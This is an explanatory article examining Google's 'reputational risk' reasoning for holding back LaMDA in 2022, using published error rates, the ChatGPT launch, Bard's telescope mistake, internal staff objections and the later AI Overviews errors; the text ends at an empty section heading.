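# Google's "reputational risk" explanation for holding back its chatbot in December 2022

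## What Google had built before ChatGPT

Google's "reputational risk" explanation is the argument two of its executives gave in December 2022 for moving slowly with chatbots. OpenAI, a much smaller company, had just released ChatGPT. At a company-wide meeting, Google employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity with LaMDA, a conversational program it had announced in May 2021. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that a chatbot's mistakes would hurt Google more than they would hurt a startup, because they could reduce trust in Google's other products, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, which relays CNBC's report of the meeting.

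Whether that was a good reason depends partly on how often LaMDA was wrong. Google's researchers had measured this and published the figures eleven months before the meeting.

### Why language models make things up

LaMDA and ChatGPT are both large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. This training lets them write and converse, but it rewards likely continuations, which may be false. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

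Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain hallucination statistically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If the training text never mentioned somebody's birthday, the model cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, yet a date normally comes next in such a sentence. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted to its text in the usual way will make errors like this even if the text contains no mistakes. Their proof uses the model to classify sentences, counting a sentence as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying, and it classifies badly where there is no pattern to learn. So if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth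 of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach a model to say when it doesn't know an answer. But most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that abstains. Chatbots had this problem in 2022, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, still find it in the most advanced models.

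### Meena

Google's work on chatbots that could talk about anything was public by January 2020, when *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) presented Meena. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 40 billion words of public social media conversation. The researchers hired crowdworkers to judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation or would fit dozens of others. Meena averaged 79% across the two measures, compared with 86% for people, and scored 23 points above the existing chatbots in the comparison.

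That score is a poor measure of hallucination. The researchers told crowdworkers to mark factually wrong replies as not making sense, but also to judge by common sense, so a plausible false date could easily pass. "I don't know" could earn only half marks, because it makes sense but is not specific. Kalai and colleagues blame similar grading for guessing by language models.

Google did not let the public try Meena. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, that Google was not releasing even a research demonstration because of difficulties with safety and bias. Google was still weighing whether to share the trained model itself, and might do so within months. The post lists factual accuracy among subjects for later work and contains nothing about Google's reputation. Google's explanation in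 December 2022 therefore differed at least partly from the one it gave in 2020, although both led to the same decision.

### LaMDA and its error rates

LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, followed in May 2021. Google demonstrated it speaking as Pluto and as a paper plane, which called its questioner "my good friend" (The Next Web, 2021). In its announcement, *LaMDA*, Google promised free-flowing conversation on a seemingly endless number of topics. LaMDA was not yet in any product, but 9to5Google reported that Google planned to use it eventually in Assistant, Search and Workspace. Wrong answers would matter most to the company in Search. Google was also more concerned about accuracy than it had been with Meena. "Being Google, we also care a lot about factuality," it wrote, acknowledging that language models often struggle with facts.

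Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) published the technical details in *LaMDA* in January 2022. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena, and learned from 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text. The researchers then fine-tuned it in two stages, training it further on a much smaller set of examples that people had labelled or corrected. In the first stage, they taught the model to predict how crowdworkers would rate its replies, so that it could draft several, discard those it scored as unsafe and send the best of the rest. In the second, they taught it to look up information.

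In one example from the paper, a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and the model drafted a reply with the plausible but false claim that she had inspired Miró. Miró's career was over by the end of the 1960s, and Gascoigne did not have a solo exhibition until the following decade. Before the user saw anything, the model queried a search system about the two artists and received snippets that did not support the claim. It replaced the claim with one that the snippets did support, that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement, and added a link to the source.

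Thoppilan and colleagues measured the results in three areas, with crowdworkers as the judges in each:

- **Quality** combined Meena's two questions with a third, whether the reply was interesting. Five people rated each reply, and it passed a question if at least three said yes. A reply that failed on sense failed the other two automatically.
- **Safety** meant that a reply broke none of a list of rules, for example against slurs or violent content. Three people rated each reply, and at least two had to clear it on every rule. The test conversations came from a set in which people had deliberately tried to provoke bad replies.
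- **Groundedness** was the share of replies making claims about the outside world that authoritative sources could support. Small talk did not count. Three people judged each of 784 replies, and the majority decided.

The scores for the 137-billion-parameter model, in percent, were as follows.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After tuning for quality and safety | After also learning to look things up |
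|---|---|---|---|
| Makes sense | 80.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| Specific | 49.8 | 77.1 | 79.0 |
| Interesting | 15.8 | 23.2 | 25.7 |
| Safe | 88.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 |
| Grounded | 57.9 | 67.9 | 73.2 |

The last row matters most for the reputational argument. Even the finished model failed on groundedness in 26.8% of the replies in which it made factual claims, down from 42.1% before fine-tuning. About two thirds of that improvement came in the first stage, before the model had learned to use a search system. Groundedness also rose only slowly with size. Without fine-tuning, a version with 2 billion parameters scored 45%, and a model nearly seventy times larger scored about 13 points higher.

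The 26.8% figure is not the share of LaMDA's answers that were false, because a claim can be true even if raters find no source for it, and a claim that matches its source can be false if the source is wrong. Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) also mention in *LaMDA*, a summary for Google's research blog, that the safety and groundedness test sets "were designed to be especially difficult". LaMDA might have done better on everyday questions. But a separate trial in the same paper gave a similar result on a much narrower subject. When the model played Mount Everest and answered questions about the mountain, about 30% of its replies contained facts that raters could not trace to a known source.

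Some of the mistakes that Thoppilan and colleagues printed would have been embarrassing in a search engine. LaMDA had a calculator among its tools, but when asked how many apples remain after someone with 184,624 gives away 18,371, it answered six and supplied a link. In another conversation it twice correctly denied that Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon, then said a few turns later that he had brought back moon rocks. It also described *The Queen* as a film about the fashion designer Alexander McQueen.

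The researchers did not present LaMDA as ready for the public. They called the paper a recipe from which Google might eventually make versions for specific applications, and they claimed progress on accuracy only for simple questions of fact. The model's safety and groundedness remained well below those of crowdworkers who had their own search tools. This was the system in early 2022, and Google kept working on it. In May, *Understanding the world through language* (Ghahramani, 2022) announced a successor, LaMDA 2, and reported "great progress" on quality, safety and groundedness, but gave no new scores.

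### AI Test Kitchen

By then Google had let thousands of its own employees try LaMDA, according to a company statement quoted in *Google Demos New Conversational AI Model and Opens AI Test Kitchen*. Google planned to let outsiders use LaMDA 2 through an app, AI Test Kitchen, which it would open gradually to small groups.

LaMDA became famous before it opened. In June 2022 Google suspended Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed that LaMDA was sentient and had published transcripts of his conversations with it (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). Google fired him in July for violating company policies and called his claims "wholly unfounded", according to Israel Hayom's *Google fires engineer who claimed company's AI chatbot 'sentient'* (2022).

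Google began releasing the app to the public on 25 August 2022, when SiliconANGLE published *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). People had to request access, and small groups of Android users in the United States got it first. The app had three demonstrations, which Google (2022) described when it brought the app to New Zealand in October. In "Imagine It", the user named a place and LaMDA offered ways to explore it in the imagination. In "List It", the user gave a goal or topic and LaMDA broke it down into subtasks. "Talk About It (Dogs Edition)" was the only open-ended conversation of the three, and LaMDA was supposed to keep it to "dogs and only dogs" even if the user changed the subject.

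These limits were in addition to filters for sexual, hateful, violent and illegal content and for personal information. Google had also brought in specialists, who spent dedicated rounds trying to make LaMDA give bad replies and found more harmful ones, some of them subtle. Google wrote that its protections had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. Users could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue, and the company would use the ratings to improve later products.

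In early November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT's release, Zoubin Ghahramani, then a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that it would not yet be responsible to let people produce material "en masse without any controls" (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). This is evidence against the idea that Google invented its worries in December, though the remarks O'Brien quotes are about responsibility and information quality and do not mention the company's reputation.

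### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview and expected little of it. Some employees had bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days.

OpenAI (2022) acknowledged in its launch post that ChatGPT, too, "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". OpenAI said this was hard to fix because the part of the training that rewarded good answers had no source of truth to check them against, and because a model trained to be more cautious would refuse questions it could answer correctly. The post did not include a figure for how often ChatGPT was wrong, so there is nothing to compare with LaMDA's 73.2%. OpenAI also had a filter for unsafe content,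 but expected it to miss some. It asked users to report problems, much as Google did in AI Test Kitchen.

The public could do more with ChatGPT than with LaMDA. Anyone with an internet connection could ask ChatGPT about any subject, follow up, object to the answer or change the topic. OpenAI's first example was a programmer asking for help with faulty code, and Gizmodo reported that within about a week people had also made it write poetry and parody Bible verses. LaMDA may have been capable of much of this. The paper includes conversations in which it attempts computer code and tells a story in three languages. But members of the public who got through Google's waiting list could only ask it to describe an imaginary place, break a task into subtasks or chat about dogs.

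## What Pichai and Dean told staff

Google held the company-wide ("all-hands") meeting in the first half of December 2022. In *'It's Super Important We Get This Right'*, an Entrepreneur article, Bienasz reports that one employee asked whether keeping the company's technology from the public was a "missed opportunity for Google, considering we've had LaMDA for a while". Other employees agreed, and Windows Central's *Google won't make a competitor to Microsoft Azure-powered ChatGPT* describes the question as the highest rated of the meeting.

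This exchange became public through CNBC, and TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* points out that CNBC did not disclose its source. The other outlets relayed CNBC's report, so the quotation has only one source, although five of them printed it. None gives the date of the meeting. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* places it "this week" and Bienasz "last week". Hemmadi (2022), in *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance*, also wrote "last week", but on 21 December. 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* appeared on 14 December, so the meeting took place at most two weeks after ChatGPT's release.

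### Dean's answer

Dean said the conversational approach "really strikes a need that people seem to have", but that the models "can make stuff up". He said a model that isn't sure of something might tell you that elephants lay the largest eggs of any animal. He laughed as he gave the example, according to 9to5Google.

Dean's words apply to language models in general, including LaMDA, which had failed on groundedness in about a quarter of its replies that made factual claims. Gizmodo, however, took them as a dig at competitors that had already released their models.

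Dean thought the most important faults depended on the use. For "search-like applications", he said, "the factuality issues are really important", while for other applications "bias and toxicity and safety issues are also paramount" (BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* has the full remark).

The outlets quote Dean's phrase "reputational risk" and his comment that Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", but no complete sentence in which he explains why the risk was greater for Google.

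Dean also said that Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products". Until then it had mostly used language models "under the covers", and he wanted to make them more prominent. The Independent gives the example of technology from LaMDA's development, which helped Search recognise when somebody might need personal help and direct them to an organisation that offered it. "But, it's super important we get this right," Dean said. He was defending a delay, though he is not quoted giving a date or promising a public chatbot, and "real products" could have meant Search or Assistant.

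### Pichai's answer

Pichai told staff that Google had to be "bold and responsible" with AI chat and balance the two. According to Bienasz, he said Google had "a lot" planned for 2023, which would be a "point of inflection" for AI in conversation and in search. He added that Google could "dramatically evolve as well as ship new stuff".

None of these quotations mentions reputation or startups, and they are too general to explain the delay. A company could call itself bold and responsible whether it launched a chatbot the next day or in three years, and Pichai did not say how much weight he gave to boldness or to responsibility. The outlets mostly quote him on the coming year, but the employee had asked about an opportunity Google might already have missed.

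### How the story changed in retelling

The outlets had the same report to work from, but they disagreed about who had made the reputational argument.

| Outlet or writer | From the headline | Who made the reputational argument |
|---|---|---|
| Bienasz | "Don't Expect a Google-Built Competitor Right Away" | Dean |
| Windows Central | "Google won't make a competitor" | Dean |
| BGR | "Google Won't Risk Its Reputation" | Both men, but Dean alone compared Google with a startup |
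| Gizmodo | "Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward" | Both men |
| TechRadar | "Google is worried it's behind the times" | Both men |
| The Independent | "Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor" | Google, then both men |
| 9to5Google | "taking cautious approach to ChatGPT" | Nobody; the article does not mention reputation |

Dean probably used the words "reputational risk". Pichai may have agreed, or made the same argument in words that nobody quoted. The Independent changes the story most. It opens by reporting the fear about reputation as something Google "has said", which makes an answer to employees sound like a public announcement.

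Some headlines also made the decision sound more final than it was. Windows Central wrote that Google "won't make a competitor" but added "at least for now", and its article quotes Dean on getting the technology into real products. The Independent reported that Google would mostly keep the technology in background uses for now, then quoted Dean saying he wanted to bring it out of the background. The headlines had some basis, since Google had no chatbot to announce and Dean had set no date, but "right away", in Bienasz's headline, is closer to what he said. Google announced Bard less than two months after these articles.

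Some reports also changed smaller details. Gizmodo reported that Dean was particularly worried about bias, toxicity and safety in search, but he had named factuality as the concern for search and the other three for other applications. TechRadar reported that the employee asked about putting AI into Google's search function, though the words Bienasz quotes are about LaMDA. These details matter because the reputational argument is much stronger for a search engine than for a chatbot that people use to write poems.

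### Why a mistake might cost Google more

Put together from these reports, the argument has four premises:

1. Google's chatbot and a startup's chatbot are wrong equally often.
2. Google's chatbot would reach more people.
3. People expect correct answers from Google.
4. If Google's chatbot misleads them, they will trust Search less as well.

If all four are true, the same error rate does more damage to Google than to the startup, and Google should wait until its model is more accurate.

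According to BGR, Pichai and Dean told staff that Google had capabilities similar to ChatGPT's. Nobody had shown that LaMDA and ChatGPT had equal error rates, and OpenAI had published no figure to compare with LaMDA's. But the reputational risk argument doesn't depend on Google's model being worse, so the executives could make it without conceding that OpenAI was ahead.

A larger audience asks more questions, which gives a chatbot more chances to go badly wrong. If one answer in 10 million is bad enough to make the news, a chatbot that gives 2 million answers has about an 18% chance of producing at least one, and a chatbot that gives 20 million has about an 86% chance. BGR points out that Google provides search results to billions of people. But ChatGPT's audience wasn't small either, and Google could have limited the number of people using its chatbot, as it was already doing with AI Test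 Kitchen.

The difference in expectations is more convincing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could write of ChatGPT on Twitter that it was "a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now", but Google could hardly put such a warning above its search results. The technology analyst Dexter Thillien told O'Brien that wrong answers are "not great for a search engine". Pichai later said that a "search quality bias" had given Google a higher bar, according to The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch*.

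ChatGPT soon made mistakes that would have been very damaging to Google. Windows Central reported that one user shared an answer recommending adding crushed porcelain to breast milk to help a baby's digestion. Another user got it to write lyrics saying that a woman in a lab coat is probably there to clean the floor. ChatGPT remained hugely popular, which fits the claim that a startup can survive errors that Google could not. But it would also fit if people forgive any useful chatbot, including one from Google. Nobody could tell which explanation was right while Google's chatbot was unavailable.

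The last premise, that distrust would spread to Search, has the least evidence. Gizmodo asked whether people would trust their search results as much if LaMDA began producing hateful misinformation, and cited Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist messages and expressing sympathy for Hitler. Tay is good evidence that a large company's chatbot can fail quickly and in public. But the argument requires damage to Microsoft's other products, and Gizmodo does not report any. Google could also have reduced the risk by giving the chatbot a separate name and keeping it off the search page.

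### A worked example

The argument can be written as a comparison between the gain from launching and the expected loss, which is the chance of a serious error multiplied by the damage it would do. If the gain is larger, the company should launch.

Suppose a startup and Google each plan a limited release to the same number of people, so both have the same chance of a serious error. The figures are invented.

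| | Startup | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious error | 20% | 20% |
| Damage if it happens | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Expected loss | $20 million | $2 billion |
| Gain from launching | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Gain minus expected loss | +$180 million | −$1 billion |

The startup should launch and Google should not, even though their models are equally accurate and Google would gain five times as much. The startup should launch even if a serious error is certain, because it stands to gain more than it can lose. Google should launch only if it can cut the chance of a serious error from 20% to below 10%.

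Google's result depends almost entirely on Search. If $9.5 billion of the $10 billion in damage came from people losing trust in Search, only $500 million would come from the failure of the chatbot itself. Without the damage to Search, Google's expected loss would be 20% of $500 million, or $100 million, and launching would leave it $900 million better off. So someone who accepts the rest of the argument but doubts that the damage would spread to Search should reach the opposite conclusion.

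### The cost of waiting

This calculation treats waiting as free. It isn't free if people are getting used to a rival's chatbot in the meantime, and perhaps asking it things they would once have typed into Google. With that cost included, Google should launch if

gain from launching + cost of waiting > chance of a serious error × damage.

Before ChatGPT, people who wanted a capable chatbot had few alternatives. Suppose waiting would cost Google $100 million and launching has an expected loss of $1 billion, so Google waits. After ChatGPT, suppose the cost of waiting rises to $3 billion while the expected loss from launching stays at $1 billion. Google should now launch, even though its model is no more accurate and the chance of a serious error is still 20%.

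This assumes that a launch would keep every user Google would otherwise lose. If it kept only half of them, Google would lose another $1.5 billion after launching, for a total of $2.5 billion. That is still slightly less than the $3 billion it would lose by waiting.

A rival can also change the decision by reducing the damage a mistake would do. If people learned from using ChatGPT to expect mistakes from chatbots, a mistake by Google's chatbot might shock them less. If the damage fell from $10 billion to $4 billion, the expected loss would be $800 million, less than the $1 billion gain, and Google should launch even if waiting cost nothing.

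People disagreed at the time about how much Google had to lose by waiting. TechRadar reported that Brian Nowak, Morgan Stanley's lead analyst for Google's parent company, described a fear that language models could take market share and disrupt Google's position "as the entry point for people on the Internet". Thillien, however, told O'Brien that ChatGPT was too inaccurate, outdated and expensive to run to seriously threaten Google's search business.

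The gain was also uncertain. O'Brien found the benefits of chatbots clearer for Microsoft, which sells workplace software, than for Google, which depends largely on search advertising. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Dean said that Google had looked at chatbots from the perspective of search, where "you want to get the right answer 100% of the time, ideally". It "didn't quite appreciate" their value for tasks nobody would give a search engine, such as summarising a text or drafting a note to a vet. Mistakes in a draft matter less because the user can correct them before sending it. Asked to account for competitors' lead, Dean said that "maybe" Google would have liked to release its chatbot earlier.

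By the end of January 2023, Google had told an AI team to put a response to ChatGPT ahead of other work, according to an internal memo that CNBC reported and O'Brien cites. This change is easier to explain if Google had been protecting its reputation than if it had been protecting users. A rival's launch doesn't make bad advice about a baby's digestion any less dangerous, but it gives a company worried about its own losses a new reason to launch if waiting would lose it money.

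Ghahramani's explanation in November falls between the two. He did not think it was responsible for Google "to be the people driving" an uncontrolled release. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, even this reason for caution became weaker, although Google's model had not improved.

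## The "code red" and the release of Bard

On 21 December 2022, a week after 9to5Google's article about the all-hands meeting, Grant and Metz reported in *The New York Times* that ChatGPT had led Google's management to declare a "code red", which they compared to pulling a fire alarm. Citing a memo and an audio recording, they wrote that Pichai had "upended the work of numerous groups" to respond to ChatGPT. Google had moved people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products, targeted for a conference in May. One executive described the effort as make or break for Google's future.

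This was consistent with Dean's statement to staff that Google wanted to get language models "into real products". But Dean had been explaining why Google was moving slowly, and within days the company was reportedly in a hurry. The risk to its reputation remained. Grant and Metz wrote in the same article that false or toxic answers could damage a brand Google had spent decades building, while newer companies might accept complaints in exchange for growth.

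In January 2023 the *Times* reported that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had returned to help. They had not been closely involved in running the company since 2019. Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*, which relays the report, says the founders held several meetings with executives in December and approved plans to add more chatbot features to the search engine.

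The *Times* had also seen a presentation on Google's plan to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI products. A fast-track process called the "Green Lane" would push the employees who checked AI for fairness and ethics to approve it sooner, and product teams would do some of their own reviews. Sam Altman tweeted that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and the plan for faster approvals supports his reading. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told the *Times* that it was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was "helpful and safe".

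### Pichai's denial

At the end of March, Pichai disputed part of this story in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (Newton and Roose, 2023), an interview for the podcast *Hard Fork*. Asked about reports that he had declared a code red in December, he replied, "I did not issue a code red." He then conceded that other people had "probably sent emails saying there is a code red", and said he was asking teams to move with urgency.

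The denial is narrower than it sounds. Grant and Metz had written that "Google's management" declared the code red, and Roose described it that way earlier in the same episode, but Newton attributed the declaration to Pichai personally. Pichai could therefore deny Newton's version without denying that managers below him had used the term, or that he had reorganised teams because of ChatGPT.

Accounts also differed on what the code red involved. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google*, Bloomberg's sources said Google had months to add generative AI, which produces text or images, to every major service with more than a billion users. Newton understood that many employees' bonuses and promotions now depended on AI goals. But Google's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had mostly encouraged staff to test its AI products and that most employees would spend no extra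 time on AI.

When Newton asked about the Green Lane, Pichai said that Google was trying to remove bottlenecks and that its commitment to safety was "unwavering". Neither mentioned the plan to recalibrate risk.

Earlier in the interview, Roose had asked Pichai how far safety was the reason Bard didn't come out in 2022, a version of the question employees had asked in December. "It's tough to say," Pichai answered, and talked mainly about how hard it is to turn a technology into a product people want. But he suggested that Google had looked "maybe, a bit more" at where the models went wrong, while users saw their potential. He did not repeat the argument that mistakes would hurt Google more than a startup, and he did not think OpenAI had been reckless.

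### The telescope mistake

*The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) reports that Pichai promised investors at the start of February that Google would release its latest AI "very soon". Pichai announced Bard on Monday 6 February in *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023). Google would give it to "trusted testers" first and to the public in the coming weeks. He promised to be "bold and responsible", the phrase he had used with staff in December.

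Bard ran on a smaller, "lightweight" version of LaMDA. In the announcement, Pichai said this model needed much less computing power, so Google could serve more people and collect more feedback. On *Hard Fork* he cited caution, saying Google did not want to release a more capable model before it was sure it could handle one. He compared Bard to "a souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars. Both reasons may be true, but a smaller model is a strange precaution against wrong answers, because smaller versions of LaMDA had lower groundedness than larger ones in the LaMDA paper.

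Pichai's announcement suggested asking Bard to explain discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old. Google also posted an advertisement on Twitter in which Bard's answer to such a question included the claim that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. CNN's Thorbecke pointed out in *Google shares lose $100 billion after company's AI chatbot makes an error* that the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had done so in 2004.

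Reuters was the first to report the mistake, on Wednesday 8 February. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day, which took $100 billion off its market value. Google responded that the error "highlights the importance of a rigorous testing process", and said it was starting one that week.

The mistake was unusually avoidable because Google had picked the answer for an advertisement and could have checked it first, whereas most of a chatbot's answers reach the user before anyone at the company can check them. Olson (2023) reports in *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* that social media users said Google could have checked the claim by Googling it.

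### Why the share fall is weak evidence

The $100 billion loss that followed one sentence about a telescope supports Dean less strongly than it seems to, because Google had a bad week for other reasons too. The loss was ten times the damage assumed for Google in the worked example above.

On Tuesday, the day before the fall, Microsoft had presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, that included the technology behind ChatGPT. On Wednesday Google held its own event in Paris, which "failed to dazzle", according to RTÉ's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong*. Google did not explain there how or when it would add Bard to its search engine, whereas people could already use the new Bing. Reuters reported the telescope error just before the event began. Investors were therefore reacting to a mistake, a disappointing presentation and a stronger competitor at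 about the same time, and we cannot tell from a single day's price how much each contributed. Olson reports that Microsoft's shares rose 3%, which suggests that at least some of the reaction was about competition.

Even the part of the fall that the mistake caused has two possible explanations. Investors may have thought that people would stop trusting Google, which is Dean's argument, or they may have taken the mistake as a sign that Google was behind OpenAI and had rushed. In the second case, they valued Google less because its technology seemed weak, and a startup that botched its first demonstration might lose investors for the same reason.

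The shares were also already volatile. They had lost 40% in 2022 and gained 15% in 2023 before the fall, according to RTÉ, so after losing 7.7% they were still up about 6% on the year. A share price measures what investors expect, so finding out whether the mistake reduced trust in Search would require checking whether people used it less afterwards.

A better test would be the same kind of mistake by a company with less to lose in search, and Microsoft soon provided something close to that. A week after Alphabet's fall, Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft's Bing demonstration had also contained errors, and that CNN had found Bing crediting answers to sources that did not contain the information. Microsoft replied that it expected mistakes during the preview, and it continued expanding access.

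Microsoft was also a large company, so size alone did not make errors too risky. But Microsoft had much less to lose in search. The US Justice Department argued in its antitrust case against Google that the company received 16 times as much search data as its closest competitor, according to *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023). Dean's argument works better as a comparison between a company that dominates search and one that doesn't.

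### Staff objections

At another all-hands meeting, on 2 March, a Google employee called the demonstration "demoralizing" and asked what had really happened. Jack Krawczyk, who led work on Bard, replied that Bard had not launched yet and that Google was still testing it. Another employee asked why search should be the first big use for models that were "not good at ensuring their text is fact-based". Krawczyk answered that "Bard is not search", but admitted that Google could not stop people from using it that way. *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) relays these remarks from CNBC, which had obtained audio of the meeting.

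Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and the United Kingdom on 21 March, with a waiting list. Google's *Try Bard and share your feedback* called it an experiment and deliberately included one of its mistakes, a wrong scientific name for a houseplant. Google limited the length of conversations and added a "Google it" button so that people could check answers in Search. *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* (Prakash, 2023) reports that Pichai warned employees that "things will go wrong", and that Bard was soon calling Google a monopoly and asking the government to break it up.

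These precautions all addressed Dean's problem, most of them by limiting the damage from a wrong answer. Someone who has just read that Bard gets plant names wrong will be less shocked when it gets something else wrong, and may not hold the error against Search. Google could have done the same with LaMDA in 2022.

In April, Bloomberg published a much less flattering account of the launch, based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) carries it in full. Employees who tested Bard shortly before its release called it "a pathological liar" and "cringe-worthy". One wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. Another said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee posted a message asking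 Google not to launch Bard because it was "worse than useless". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

According to the employees, Google's leaders had decided in December that the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment. That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the reviewers responsible for Google's AI principles that they might have to compromise. Products would still need to score 100% on child safety to launch, but 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

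In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they said Bard was not ready and could cause harm. Gennai overruled it, according to people familiar with the matter. She replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel said responsible AI remained a top priority.

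Most of Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and people who worked on AI ethics at Google had reason to be unhappy, since the company had laid off at least three members of the responsible AI team in January. Some employees disagreed with the critics and thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Still, Gennai's statement confirms the most important part of the story, that reviewers raised serious risks and senior leaders launched Bard anyway. She disputed who made the decision and described the conditions attached to it, but she did not say the reviewers were wrong.

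Google had still not solved the hallucination problem Dean described in December. In April, Pichai said that "no one in the field" had solved it, according to Fortune (2023).

### Tay, Galactica and ChatGPT

Other companies' releases offer a rough test of whether mistakes hurt large companies more than small ones. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after it posted racist messages. Meta withdrew the public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, in November 2022, days after releasing it, because critics showed that it produced convincing nonsense. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that month. ChatGPT also made things up, but OpenAI kept it online and its user base grew.

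Two large companies retreated and a startup did not, which is consistent with Dean's argument, but their products were also very different. Tay posted on Twitter, where everyone could see its worst replies, while ChatGPT answered people in private unless they shared its answers. Meta offered Galactica as a tool for science, where a plausible falsehood is especially harmful. Dean had made a similar distinction when he said factuality mattered most for "search-like applications". ChatGPT's users could ask it for a poem or help with code, and many evidently found it useful enough to put up with its errors.

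Tay also did little lasting damage to Microsoft's ambitions. Seven years later, the company was investing about $10 billion in OpenAI and adding a chatbot to its search engine.

Despite its mistakes, ChatGPT became much more popular than Google's chatbot, which Google had by then renamed Gemini. In March 2025, Google estimated that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and the Gemini app about 140 million, according to the remedies decision in the antitrust case *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta 2025). ChatGPT showed that a chatbot could make frequent errors and still grow enormously, which was far from obvious when Dean spoke, but this doesn't prove that people would have forgiven Google in 2022.

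Google faced further embarrassment in February 2024 over accusations that Gemini was racially biased. Pichai wrote that people trusted Google's products because the company had always tried to give them helpful, accurate and unbiased information. Hetzner (2024) thought the incident "may have tarnished that image". This is the kind of damage Dean feared, but it is one journalist's cautious judgement, and confirming it would require evidence about people's behaviour.

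### AI Overviews

Google was slower to add generated answers to Search. Alba and Nylen report that in October 2023, seven months after Bard's release, Google offered these answers only to people in the United States, India and Japan who had opted in, and warned them about the answers' limitations. This fits Dean's view that accuracy matters more in search than elsewhere.

In 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, generated answers that appear among ordinary search results. Goodwin's *Head of Google Search* reports that these answers soon included advice to use glue in cooking and to eat rocks. Google said that some of the screenshots were fake and that other errors arose on subjects with little good information on the web. It had found violations of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. That rate does not measure accuracy, since an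 answer can be wrong without breaking a content policy.

Goodwin, citing CNBC, reports that Liz Reid, the head of Search, discussed the errors at an all-hands meeting. She told staff that Google should not hold back features because of "occasional problems", but should take risks "thoughtfully", test extensively and fix what it missed. Dean had used the risk of errors to explain a delay, whereas Reid argued against holding back features even after errors had occurred in the product where Google had most to lose.

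Because Google put AI Overviews directly into Search, they are the best available test of whether generated mistakes drive people away from it. Mehta found that Google searches in the United States had risen by 1.5 to 2% since AI Overviews were introduced, and that the feature had potentially strengthened Google's position. If the glue and rocks answers caused a large loss of trust, it did not show up as an overall fall in American searches. But searches might have risen more without the errors, and people can keep using a search engine they trust less. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, but he suggested that chatbots were the reason.

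## Other explanations for the delay

The Apple executive's testimony points to a financial reason for caution. Even a chatbot that was never wrong could cost Google money if people searched less because it had already answered their questions.

### Fewer clicks on advertisements

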